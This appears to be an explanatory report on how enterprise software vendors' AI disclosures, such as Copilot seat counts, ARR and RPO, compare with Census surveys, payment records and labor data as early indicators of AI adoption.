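# Enterprise software disclosures as early indicators of AI adoption

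## What software companies disclose and what counts as AI diffusion

Enterprise software is the software that organizations buy to run themselves, such as programs for documents and email, customer records, accounting, payroll and help desks. Vendors now sell artificial intelligence (AI) with it, sometimes as an assistant inside a familiar program and sometimes as an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to carry out a multi-step task with little human direction. Publicly traded vendors also report to investors, and many publish figures about their AI business, such as the number of AI licenses sold or the yearly value of AI contracts. A vendor disclosure is any such figure or statement in a filing, earnings release or earnings call. Investors use vendor disclosures to value the companies, and forecasters use them as early signs of how fast AI is spreading through the economy.

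SAP, a German company whose software handles accounting and supply chains for many large firms, made a typical disclosure in its *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Financial Results*. Its CEO, Christian Klein, reported that SAP Business AI, the brand name for its AI features, was part of "two thirds of our Q4 cloud order entry."

Order entry is the value of the contracts that customers signed in the quarter, so Klein's two thirds is most naturally read as a share of new orders by value, which can be very different from the share of customers. Suppose one customer signs for €200 million with AI in the package, and ten others sign for €10 million each without it. AI is then included in two thirds of order entry but bought by only one customer in eleven. A signed contract also doesn't show whether anyone at that customer has opened the product, let alone handed work over to it, which is what a forecaster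 cares about.

### From capability to jobs

People use "AI progress" to mean both capability and diffusion. Capability is what a model can do under good conditions. AI diffusion is the spread of those capabilities into use across firms, workers and tasks. A model that can settle simple insurance claims has that capability on the day it is released. Diffusion begins when an insurer uses it on real claims, and continues as more insurers use it for more of their claims. Vendor disclosures are evidence about diffusion but poor evidence about capability, because a strong model can sell slowly and customers who fear missing out can make a mediocre one sell well.

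Several steps separate a capable model from a change in the job market:

1. Capability: the model can do the task.
2. Access: workers can reach the model through a product that their employer allows.
3. Payment: the employer buys it.
4. Regular use: people work with it week after week.
5. Task automation: AI completes work that a person would otherwise have done.
6. Effects on output and jobs.

A vendor figure usually measures one of these links, so anyone reasoning from payment to employment has to justify each step in between.

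The early gaps in the chain come mostly from permissions and from how vendors package AI features. A company's lawyers may deny a model access to customer data that it is capable of processing. When a company does have access, outsiders may still see no payment, because the vendor may include AI features in the price of the base product. Employees may also use a free chatbot regularly on their own accounts, without their employer paying anything. Firms skip links or go through them in a different order, so the chain is best used to identify which stage each figure measures.

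Software buyers know well that a company can pay for a program and hardly use it, and they call such programs shelfware. A firm may buy licenses before it needs them to get a discount, or because the board wants an AI strategy, and then find that training people takes a year.

Regular use also falls short of automation. An office worker who asks an AI assistant to tidy up her emails every morning is a regular user, but she still writes the emails. The definition of task automation given above excludes drafts that a person has to finish. It also excludes work that nobody would have bothered to do before, such as writing meeting summaries for people who used to do without them.

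The step from automated tasks to jobs is the least certain. An insurer whose clerks save an hour a day may cut staff, stop replacing those who leave, handle more claims with the same people, or lose the hour to checking the AI's output. Employment falls only in the first two cases, so even a perfect count of automated tasks would not be enough to determine whether employment would rise or fall, or by how much.

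### Where the figures appear

Companies listed in the United States publish through four main channels, and outside accountants check them to very different degrees. Form 10-K, the annual report, contains financial statements that an independent auditor has examined. Form 10-Q, the quarterly report, contains statements that the auditor has only reviewed, a lighter procedure that consists mostly of questions to managers and checks on whether the numbers hang together. Before the 10-Q, or on the same day, comes the earnings release, which the company attaches to a Form 8-K, the form for prompt announcements. Around the same time executives hold an earnings call, where they read prepared remarks and answer analysts' questions. No auditor's opinion covers the release or the call, and some information comes out only on the call. In Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release of October 28, 2026, for instance,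 the company left its guidance for coming quarters to the call. (SAP, as a foreign company, uses a parallel set of forms, with an annual report on Form 20-F.)

In general, the more directly a figure measures people's use of AI, the less outside checking it has had. Revenue is audited because it is part of the financial statements, but most AI figures are unaudited. Seat counts, active users and completed tasks are operating metrics, which fall outside the accounting rules and which each company defines itself. If they appear in a 10-K or 10-Q at all, they are usually in Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), an unaudited section where managers explain the results in their own words.

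The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States, has issued guidance on such numbers, including subscriber counts and daily or monthly active users (Federal Register, 2020). It generally expects a company that gives a metric in its MD&A to define it, explain how it is calculated, say why it is useful to investors, and describe how management uses it. If a company makes a material change to its method, it should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affected the numbers. If the change is significant, it should also consider recasting earlier figures to make them comparable with the new ones. Companies recast earlier figures in 2026. For example, Salesforce, the largest seller of customer-record software, compared its latest count of AI tasks with a restated earlier one, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue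 Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026).

The Federal Register guidance is loosely worded ("consider") and leaves the definitions to the companies, so two vendors can both follow it exactly and still count seats differently. The stricter rules for adjusted profit figures do not apply either. Those rules require a company to reconcile a "non-GAAP" measure, meaning one that departs from standard US accounting, to the nearest standard figure. The Commission has long held that subscriber numbers are not non-GAAP measures, and the accounts contain no figure to which a seat count could be reconciled.

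SEC staff sometimes compare what executives say on earnings calls with what the company files. In one exchange of letters reproduced by JD Supra, a publisher of legal commentary, the staff noticed that a company cited subscribers, unique users and churn (the rate at which customers leave) on its calls. They asked it to discuss those measures in its MD&A alongside prior-period amounts, or to explain why that was unnecessary, and the company agreed to revise its future filings. Such corrections are useful, but they come one company at a time and after the numbers are already public.

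### The metrics

Microsoft reports sales of its Copilot assistant in paid seats. A paid seat is a license for one named user, and it counts whether or not that person uses the product.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the contracts in force on a given date. It differs from revenue because a contract signed yesterday adds a full year's value to ARR today but almost nothing to revenue. No accounting rule specifies what ARR includes, so a company can widen the definition. Salesforce (2026) did this for its agent products in the same quarter that it reported their ARR had more than tripled.

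Remaining performance obligation (RPO) is contracted revenue that a company has not yet recognized because it has not yet delivered the service. Accounting rules require companies to disclose RPO in the notes to their financial statements, which makes it more reliable than ARR. Current RPO (cRPO) is the part the company expects to recognize within 12 months. ServiceNow, whose software runs help desks and other internal workflows, defines cRPO this way and reported $11.35 billion of it at the end of September 2025. Salesforce reported $66.3 billion of RPO at the end of July 2026, of which about half, $33.5 billion, was current.

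Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026) describes cRPO as "a measure of near-term bookings." That is close, but bookings are the orders of one period, while cRPO also includes the coming year's portion of contracts signed long ago. The bigger drawback for studying diffusion is that RPO normally combines all of a company's products. Microsoft reported commercial RPO of $677 billion in October 2026, up 73% in a year, while revenue from its cloud business rose 30%. Customers were evidently committing to future purchases much faster than they were taking delivery. But the total does not separate an AI assistant for accountants from ordinary data storage, or from computing capacity that another technology company rents.

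Usage-based revenue rises with consumption, not with the number of users. Vendors may charge per credit, per completed task, or per token, a fragment of text that a model processes. Many combine usage charges with subscriptions. According to Morningstar's *ServiceNow Inc*, ServiceNow's customers pay mainly by subscription, and usage charges are a further source of income from AI. Usage-based revenue reflects actual work more closely than seat counts do, because a customer that stops using the product stops paying, unless it has bought credits in advance. RPO mostly excludes pay-as-you-go charges, since customers have not committed to them.

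The attach rate is the share of a base product's customers, users or deals that also include the AI add-on. SAP's two thirds is an attach rate by order value. On a later earnings call, which Stock Alarm transcribed, an SAP executive said that AI and a data product, SAP Business Data Cloud, were key parts of more than 90% of the company's 50 largest deals. The two rates don't show growth from 67% to 90%, because the later one counts deals instead of order value, covers only the largest deals, and includes a second product.

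### One customer, one quarter

Calder Mutual, an invented insurer, illustrates the differences. All 4,000 of its employees already have a vendor's base software. On February 1, in a single order, Calder renews that software for three years and buys 1,000 seats for an AI assistant for the same term, at $30 per seat per month. Under the same contract, it pays $2 for each policyholder question that an AI agent answers. By March 31, when the vendor's quarter ends, Calder's IT department has deployed 400 of the seats, and 150 employees use the assistant in a typical week. The agent has answered 2,000 questions.

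| Figure (AI part of the order) | Calder's contribution on March 31 | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Paid seats | 1,000 | Payment |
| ARR, subscriptions only | $360,000 | Payment |
| RPO | $1,020,000 | Payment, now and later |
| cRPO | $360,000 | Payment, next 12 months |
| Subscription revenue for the quarter | $60,000 | Payment |
| Usage-based revenue for the quarter | $4,000 | Payment and use |
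| Attach rate by customer | Counts as a full "yes" | Payment |
| Attach rate by user | 25% | Payment |
| Deployed seats | 400 | Access |
| Weekly users | 150 | Regular use |
| Questions answered by the agent | 2,000 | Use, and some automation |

A thousand seats at $30 a month come to $30,000 a month, $360,000 a year, and $1,080,000 over the three-year term. After two months, the vendor has recognized $60,000 as revenue and has $1,020,000 still to be recognized. If its definition of ARR includes annualized usage, it would add $24,000 to the $360,000, because usage of the agent brought in $4,000 in those two months.

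All these numbers are correct, and a vendor could put any of them in a headline. The weekly users are 15% of the paid seats and just under 4% of Calder's workforce. The vendor's own systems record deployment and weekly use, but no accounting rule requires the vendor to publish those figures.

Task automation is missing from the table because the vendor cannot observe it. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 questions went to a clerk anyway, and policyholders asked another 700 only because a chat window was open at midnight. The agent then automated 800 tasks. Calder could estimate that number with some effort, but the vendor sees only 2,000 questions in its server logs. No clerk has lost or gained a job. Perhaps 300 other employees use a free chatbot on their phones, which none of the vendor's figures include.

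A year later, paid seats, subscription ARR and cRPO are unchanged, whether weekly users have dropped to 20 or all 400 people with a deployed seat use the assistant daily. RPO shrinks by $90,000 a quarter in both cases, only because time passes. Unless Calder changes its contract early, cRPO first falls at the end of the third March, 26 months after the signing, when only ten months of the term remain. Contract-based figures reflect what the buyer believed when it signed, whereas usage-based revenue would have changed within weeks.

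A small formula shows what a forecaster assumes in going from seats to automation. The number of tasks that the assistant automates in a week is

A = S × d × u × n × r

where S is the number of paid seats, d the share deployed, u the share of deployed seats in weekly use, n the number of tasks that the assistant completes per weekly user, and r the share of those tasks that a person would otherwise have done. At Calder S is 1,000, d is 0.4 and u is 0.375, which gives the 150 weekly users. To treat growth in S as growth in A is to assume that the other four factors hold still. They may not. If the vendor sells 50% more seats to firms like Calder while u slips from 0.375 to 0.25, the number of weekly users does not change at all. Early buyers tend to be the keenest, so a slide of that sort is quite plausible. The factors can also rise together as people learn the tool, and then seat growth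 understates the spread of automation.

### What makes a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a series that moves before the thing one wants to predict and helps to predict it. On the call that Stock Alarm transcribed, the SAP speaker called current cloud backlog, the company's near equivalent of cRPO, an "important forward-looking indicator." Backlog is a leading indicator of SAP's revenue because it turns into revenue almost by definition. The claim that it also leads AI use or employment is a different one and needs its own evidence. Such a claim has to meet three requirements, and a series can meet one and fail the others.

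The first is early publication, which means the figure has to be out before the data it is supposed to anticipate. Microsoft published its results 28 days after the quarter ended, and Salesforce took 26. That is quick for company accounts, but a contract signed on the first day of Microsoft's quarter was already 119 days old when the release came out. Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) announced that May that the SEC had proposed letting companies file reports every six months instead of the quarterly 10-Q. With the same 28-day delay, a contract signed on January 1 would then first be reflected in published results about seven months later, although companies could still issue quarterly earnings releases voluntarily. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* explained that the proposal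 does not cover foreign companies that do not file the 10-Q. The change was still a proposal in late November, when four Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms.

Whether an indicator moves before its target is a separate question from when it is published. Calder signed its contract before it put the assistant to use, so its seat count led its use. Another firm might let staff try free tools for a year and buy seats only once half of them depend on AI, in which case its seat count would lag. Which pattern is more common is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between assistants, which employees can try on their own, and agents, which somebody has to connect to the company's systems first. Whether seats lead also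 depends on the target, since seats that trail the first experiments with AI may still run well ahead of any change in employment.

The last requirement, predictive value beyond the target's own past, is the hardest to meet. AI sales and AI use have both been rising, and any two rising series will look related on a chart. A forecaster who already has last quarter's share of firms using AI can make a decent guess at the next one by extending the line. The vendor figure earns its place only if it improves on that guess. Economists test this with a regression such as

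y(t) = a + b₁y(t−1) + … + b₄y(t−4) + c₁x(t−1) + … + c₄x(t−4) + error

where y is the target, say the share of firms using AI, x is the vendor metric, and t counts quarters. If the c terms make the forecasts more accurate, above all for quarters that played no part in fitting the equation, then x carries information that y's own history lacks. This is known as Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger, although it concerns prediction and does not establish a cause. A fair test uses each vendor figure as the company first published it, because a forecaster at the time did not have the recast version.

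The equation has nine coefficients. A vendor that began reporting an AI metric for the first quarter of 2024 had 11 quarterly values by the third quarter of 2026. The four lags use up the first four, leaving seven observations, which is too few to estimate the equation. With a single lag of each series, there are three coefficients and ten observations, which is enough to run the regression but hardly enough for reliable estimates.

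## Three views of what vendor disclosures are worth

Until the quarterly series are long enough for a reliable statistical test, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and they disagree. Some think vendor disclosures are the best early sign of adoption available (the early-signal view). Others think the disclosures show what sellers would like investors to believe (the marketing view). A third group thinks researchers should measure adoption among the firms and people who use AI, and treat vendor figures as a supplement at most (the user-level view). Few people hold any of these views in pure form. A forecaster might, for example, trust a company's AI revenue but ignore its seat counts.

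### The early-signal view

On July 29, 2026, Microsoft told investors that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, had passed 30 million paid seats. Copilot added more than twice as many seats that quarter as in the previous one. The next day, Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) described the number as "a signal that points to a much broader shift." *Microsoft Copilot Hits 30 Million Seats*, from the technology research firm Futurum, agreed that it was "a commercial marker, not just a sales number."

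Sellers have an interest in promoting their own figures, but there is a serious argument for trusting those figures over surveys. A survey respondent loses nothing by ticking the box for "uses AI." A company that buys 60,000 Copilot seats at the list price of $30 a month each spends $21.6 million a year. Buyers of that size probably get a discount, but someone still has to justify the expense. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (Law, 2026) reports that ten organizations, including Boeing and Wells Fargo, have each bought at least that many seats. Sellers also count every customer, whereas a survey counts a sample and estimates the rest, and they usually publish new figures each quarter. Executives who lie to investors risk action by the SEC or a shareholder lawsuit, while a careless survey respondent risks much less.

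The forecasters who take this reasoning furthest mostly apply it to revenue, and to AI labs more than to software companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says in *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* that it collects the labs' revenue and usage because they "track how AI is already impacting the world." In *An update on AI's most important number*, also for Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) follow the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. If it passes $300 billion within another year and benchmark scores also keep rising briskly, You and Bye expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually even if the models then stop improving, because firms would still be adopting the AI that already existed.

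That last step is a claim about diffusion, which the revenue total alone cannot support, because revenue rises both when models get better and when more firms adopt existing models. You and Bye say the difference matters because diffusion slows after a few years, while revenue from technical progress can keep growing as long as the progress continues.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the arrival of very capable AI, includes revenue in its model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predicted when the "Automated Coder" would arrive, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They found that the leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points its models gained on an index that combines many benchmarks. They then guessed how much revenue the developer would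 have when the Automated Coder arrived, and used the model to work out when that would be.

Revenue was one of three methods, and the group preferred another, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. The speed-up an Automated Coder would bring is easier to estimate than the revenue. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts much earlier, and none of the simple models it listed relied on revenue. Even forecasters who like revenue as an indicator seem to set it aside when they can get data closer to what they want to predict. These forecasters wanted to predict AI research, which is fairly different from the spread of AI through ordinary firms.

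A better reason to watch revenue is that it seems to provide information that benchmarks do not. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed survey participants' predictions for 2025 and found that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. Predicting what the models could do was evidently not enough to predict what customers would pay for them. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from one survey about one year.

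Much of this may not apply to enterprise software. Epoch AI's revenue records come partly from media reports, not only from company disclosures. The labs also sell some of their AI by the token, so their revenue tracks use more closely than seat sales do. Even if You and Bye are right about Anthropic's revenue, their argument gives no reason to trust a seat count.

### The marketing view

The marketing view can be right even if every disclosure is true. The law punishes false statements to investors, but companies have a good deal of freedom to choose which true ones to make. A vendor decides which figure to publish, how to define it, and when to start and stop publishing it, as Salesforce did with one of its AI metrics.

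Microsoft began selling Copilot to businesses in November 2023 and first gave a seat count on January 28, 2026, reporting 15 million. Foley (2026) calculated in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that this was 3.3% of the 450 million commercial subscribers to Microsoft 365, the underlying office software. She added that Microsoft had recently been discounting the $30 price. J.P. Gownder of Forrester, a technology advisory firm, called this "disappointing uptake," as quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft touts M365 Copilot momentum, claims 15M paid users*.

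Before January, outsiders had little to go on except leaks. Thurrott's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Has Only 8 Million Paying Subscribers* reports that the technology critic Ed Zitron cited an anonymous source for a count of 8 million. Workforce Training Executive Intelligence, a newsletter, gives Microsoft's figure for April 2026 as more than 20 million seats, up 250% in a year, which implies just under 6 million in the spring of 2025. Zitron's figure looks about right in hindsight, since it falls between that and the 15 million of January. Microsoft needed the earlier count to calculate the growth rate, so it had usable numbers in 2025 and did not publish them while they were small. Anyone relying on its disclosures would have seen no seat count for two years before the 15 million figure.

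Growth rates without a base can also be true but uninformative. After the Wall Street Journal quoted current and former employees who said that Copilot usage was struggling, a Microsoft spokesperson told TechFinitive that usage was "up more than 10x year over year" (*Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced*). The spokesperson gave no starting figure, so nobody outside the company could work out how many people were using Copilot. What Microsoft tells its own staff can also differ from what it tells the public. In July 2026, the same month the public heard about 30 million seats, the head of Copilot, Jacob Andreou, told his team in an internal memo that the product must "earn the right to exist," according to IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption*.

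Executives also steer investors away from some figures. TechRadar's *Barely any Microsoft 365 users are actually paying for Copilot* reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, warned against judging the company's AI spending by its Azure cloud revenue, because much of the new computing capacity goes to Microsoft's own products first. Her point was reasonable, though companies tend to make such points when the comparison is unflattering.

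The BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of Boston Consulting Group, extends the complaint about figures to corporate communications, which it says reflect "what company leaders think investors want to hear." By its own measure, far fewer companies have actually adopted AI than those communications suggest.

Companies may also buy software well before they use it widely. Forrester spoke with dozens of chief information officers and other technology executives for *The Copilot Reality Check*, all from organizations that were introducing Copilot. Most were still running trials, and most were 12 to 18 months away from using it at scale. One Australian bank was testing a few hundred licenses to see whether staff would take to Copilot, whether its data were ready, and how much Copilot would cost. Those licenses are paid seats like any others, but the bank bought them to help decide whether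 it wanted the product.

Even audited revenue does not fully satisfy this camp. A sceptic replying to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the growth in AI revenue is compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow applications that are useful but don't lead much further. In a bubble, AI companies spend their investors' money on one another's services, so sales rise without much change in the rest of the economy. Microsoft's contracts give some reason for this worry, since Foley reports that OpenAI alone accounted for 45% of the company's $625 billion backlog in January.

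The marketing view is weak because a figure can be marketing and still be informative. Microsoft chose when to start publishing its count, but the count then doubled in six months, from 3.3% of its commercial subscribers to nearly 7%. In July, Forrester's Tracy Woo spoke of "accelerating Copilot adoption," as Law reports, although she said the results did not fully validate Microsoft's AI strategy. She also pointed to the large share of Microsoft's backlog that still depended on OpenAI. It is reasonable to treat a seller's figures this way, adjusting for their source and considering what they leave out.

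### The user-level view

People who want to measure adoption at the user level object less to vendors' honesty than to their limited data, which covers only their own customers. Microsoft, for example, told investors in January that "multiples more" business users had the free Copilot Chat than the paid assistant, so its headline count left out most of the people using its own AI at work. It also left out everyone with another company's chatbot on their phone. Adding the vendors' counts together does not help much, because a saleswoman with AI seats from Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP would be counted three times.

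A vendor also cannot easily say what its product has changed, because that requires a comparison with people who do not have it. PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* makes this comparison for one narrow question, whether using an AI tool at work leads people to use it at home. Many people who use ChatGPT at work also use it privately, but they might have done so anyway. PYMNTS therefore compared people exposed to each tool at work with people who use it only privately, a group that could not have been identified from server logs. In this comparison, ChatGPT's apparent advantage mostly disappeared.

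Surveys can also count people who have a license but don't use it. Recon Analytics, a research firm, has published a report titled *Why Licenses Don't Equal Adoption*, which Product Impact Pod lists among its sources. In the firm's survey of more than 150,000 Americans, only about a third of those with access to Copilot were active users, according to State of AI, a website on AI adoption. The Census Bureau asks firms about AI use, among other topics, every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Payment records show what firms spend across many vendors, and labor data come closest to measuring the effects most people care about.

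Self-interest is also a problem for this view. BCG faults surveys as well as corporate communications, because "surveys reflect what companies say about themselves." A manager who tells investors that the firm uses AI widely may well give the same answer in a survey. Respondents can also fail to realize that a familiar program now includes an AI model. Payment records show that a firm paid Microsoft but not what the AI in the software did, and employment changes for many reasons besides AI. BCG responded by building an outside-in measure of adoption for more than 600 public companies, which suggests that it thought neither surveys nor corporate communications were good enough alone.

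### Five disputed questions

Much of the argument comes down to these questions:

1. Does payment imply use?
2. Does use imply automation?
3. Does executives' language carry information?
4. Do disclosures come before other data?
5. Is their bias stable enough to correct?

Microsoft has reported on usage as well as seat counts. Law reports that on the July call, Microsoft claimed that weekly engagement with Copilot was on par with Outlook and Teams, and that customers now reached high usage (more than 80% of their users active in a given month) within days of buying rather than months. These are strong claims if they cover most seats. But someone who opens Copilot once a month counts as active, and Microsoft may be averaging engagement over active users only, which would leave out idle seats. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere but barely anyone bought it* cites surveys that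 put weekly use at 20% to 30% of licensed seats.

People who trust seat counts should change their minds if customers cut seats when their contracts end, because that would mean the seats were shelfware, paid for but not used. Any three-year Copilot contract signed at launch came up for renewal in November 2026, so this evidence should now begin to accumulate. People who distrust seat counts should change theirs if Microsoft publishes weekly users as a share of paid seats, using the same definition for several quarters, and that share stays steady as the number of seats multiplies.

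People disagree about how much AI use is automation, though hardly anyone thinks all of it is. At a North American retailer that Forrester describes, Copilot summarizes customers' case histories and suggests next steps, so staff finish cases faster. In an NHS England trial, Copilot saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day. In both cases the AI helped people who were still doing the job. The accountancy firm EY has built a purchasing agent that comes closer to automation, but Law reports that it is on track to handle just over 1,500 transactions in the coming year. That is about six per working day, at a firm that is giving Microsoft's AI tools to 400,000 employees.

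A company could settle much of this disagreement by rolling out an agent to its teams in stages, in random order, and counting the tasks that staff still complete by hand. If that number falls by about as much as the agent's task count rises, agent logs are a decent measure of automation, and the user-level camp should take them more seriously. If it hardly changes, the agent is mostly doing extra work or work that someone then redoes.

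The financial data company S&P Global (2026) found that mentions of generative AI on earnings calls rose only 4.5% between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Over roughly the same two years, by You and Bye's figures, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $2.1 billion to $30 billion. Anyone using mentions to measure diffusion would have concluded that almost nothing was happening. Mentions of cost savings from AI rose by 57%, and on average 89% of them were positive, but S&P Global also says that the savings are coming more slowly than adoption. Executives may have been describing savings that were on the way, or only savings they hoped for. One could test this by checking whether firms whose executives talked most about savings later cut their costs more than competitors whose executives said less. If they did, BCG's dismissal of such talk is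 too sweeping, and if they did not, forecasters should stop using counts of mentions as an indicator.

Whether vendor disclosures provide an early signal depends on the measure of adoption they are compared with and on what vendors withhold. Microsoft did not publish Copilot's seat count for 26 months, so the public could not use it as an early signal during that time, even if buyers had signed up early. The early-signal view would gain real support if vendor figures passed a Granger test as predictors of BTOS results. If instead the survey results predicted vendors' sales, and sales did not help predict the survey results, the order would be the reverse of what that view claims.

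The stability of the bias probably matters most to a forecaster, because a biased figure is still useful if the bias doesn't change. Lifland and colleagues make this argument about a different source, Anthropic's surveys of its own employees. The employees first said that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later they said 4 times. Lifland and colleagues assume that the employees exaggerate. But the reported gain over working without AI rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, and exaggerating both gains by the same factor would not change that ratio. The growth is therefore real unless the exaggeration grew a great deal.

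The same reasoning rescues seat counts only if the share of paid seats in weekly use holds steady.

Microsoft's recent sales give some reason to suspect drift. In the quarter when its seat additions more than doubled, the company was also selling E7, a new bundle of Copilot, its premium office plan, and tools for managing identities and agents. Customers bought millions of E7 seats in the first two months. If Microsoft counts these among the 30 million, some belong to firms that wanted the bundle for other reasons, and their employees may use Copilot less than employees of firms that chose it deliberately.

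The bias can shift when the mix of companies changes, even if no company changes its definitions. You and Bye point out that when customers buy tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price as revenue, while OpenAI books only its own cut. Anthropic's share of the two labs' combined run rate grew from about 30% to about 62% between the start of 2026 and August, so the total became more inflated. If the practice adds 20% to Anthropic's figure, combined growth over those months would be 3.3-fold on a comparable basis instead of 3.5-fold, a negligible difference. Bundling could easily distort a seat count more.

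Forecasters can test a vendor's figure, such as a seat count, by tracking its ratio to an independent measure of the same product's use over a couple of years. If the ratio is steady, or jumps only when the vendor changes its packaging, forecasters can correct for it, and even a committed sceptic should start using the figure. If the ratio varies for no visible reason, the figure is of little use for measuring diffusion, even if the vendor compiled it honestly.

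## What surveys, payment records and labor data measure

A forecaster needs an independent measure to run such a test, and the available ones differ widely. In the autumn of 2026, 25% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, while 57% of the firms in a large set of payment records paid for it in a single month. A year earlier, a survey of executives had put adoption at 78%. These sources mostly count different things, so a vendor's figure can look well ahead of adoption or well behind it, depending on the measure.

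### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

Every year, the Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees for the BTOS and divides it into six groups. It sends the questions to one group of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business gets them once every 12 weeks. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), answering is voluntary, and the sample leaves out farms, religious organizations and government bodies, among others.

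About one in ten of the businesses surveyed reply, an average of about 20,000 per survey over the last four surveys of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). The Bureau gives extra weight to replies from the states, industries and size groups with the lowest response rates, but it does not correct for interest in AI. If firms that use AI are more likely to reply to a survey that asks about it, the estimate is too high by an unknown amount.

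Starting in September 2023, the survey asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services." At first 3.7% said yes, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). By September 2025 the figure was 10%, as Goldschlag reports for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization.

The question confused people. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's own account of its interviews with respondents. Some did not think of their business as a producer of goods or services at all. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring or accounting. (Ramp, which handles companies' card and bill payments, publishes a rival measure of adoption, so it had a stake in the argument.)

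In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions," and the first survey with the new question gave 17.3%. Little of that jump can be real growth, because the old series had gained 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month, and the two readings were only about two months apart. A government shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks of that time.

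The two series can't be joined by multiplying the old one by 1.73, because the effect of the new wording differed between industries. Allen reports that the new question raised the reading for professional services by 47% and for manufacturing by 159%. The right multiplier for 2024, when a different mix of firms used AI, is unknown. A Census economist who worked on the survey told Ramp that they had opposed the change because it meant starting the series again. By the autumn of 2026, anyone testing a vendor's figures against the broader question had only about four quarters of data.

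The wording changed again on October 19, 2026, because of an executive order. The new question refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)." *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new text, which also replaces technical examples such as machine learning with business ones such as marketing and pricing. The familiar examples might increase the number of yes answers, while the strange name might reduce it.

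There is no sign of a large effect so far. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Census data, reports 24.6% for the last survey before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0%. With 20,000 replies, chance alone can move a reading of this size by about half a point either way, so there could still be a small effect.

Consecutive surveys also go to different businesses, so an average of six surveys is steadier than any single one. Willison's six-survey averages for the period ending October 4 were 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with one to four. Companies like SAP earn much of their money from large customers, so the large-firm average is the fairer comparison for their disclosures.

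The survey's results also come out quickly. Boettcher (2024), in *Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, gives the delay as two weeks. The October 22, 2026 release came 18 days after the end of the two-week period it covered, so the oldest AI use in it was 31 days old. Microsoft's results for the same quarter could include a contract that was 119 days old.

The survey also includes a question about whether businesses expect to use AI in the next six months, which gives it a leading indicator of its own. Goldschlag found that expectations began to climb in August 2024 and that actual use began to climb faster about six months later. In November 2025, businesses expected use to rise by about 4 percentage points, to about 21%, in six months. In mid-May 2026, it was 20.6%.

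Businesses' forecasts of their own AI use have since been too low. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and early May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By November 1, 25.0% were using it. Still, a seat count has to predict adoption better than this free survey forecast to be useful as an early indicator.

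### Why firms and workers seemed to disagree

Under the old question, the BTOS results appeared to contradict surveys of workers. Only 5% to 7% of firms reported using AI, while 35% to 40% of workers said they used it on the job. Some researchers concluded that firms were adopting AI slowly and that their employees were adopting it faster.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes differences in measured AI adoption to what surveys ask. The main European survey shows firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any business purpose, and for which purposes. Among European Union firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production and 35% use it in marketing and sales. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production.

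In early 2025 about 7% of US firms used AI in production. If the European relationship between use in production and use for any purpose also holds in the US, an estimated 34% of firms used AI for any purpose, which would nearly close the gap with the worker surveys.

But the Census Bureau then ran something close to the experiment and got 17%, half the projection. An up-to-date projection would have been 45% for any purpose, because the production rate had reached 10% by October 2025. The St. Louis Fed points out that a list of eight technologies probably helps people remember better than one general question does, and that special editions of the BTOS with longer lists also found higher rates. This is plausible, but changing the wording of the American question multiplied the result by 1.7, which is better evidence about American firms than a European ratio.

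How a survey weights firms matters about as much as its wording. In a town where nine firms of ten people each do not use AI, and 100 people at one firm of 500 do, 10% of firms have adopted AI. About 85% of employees work for an adopter, and about 17% use AI themselves. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the town's "AI adoption rate."

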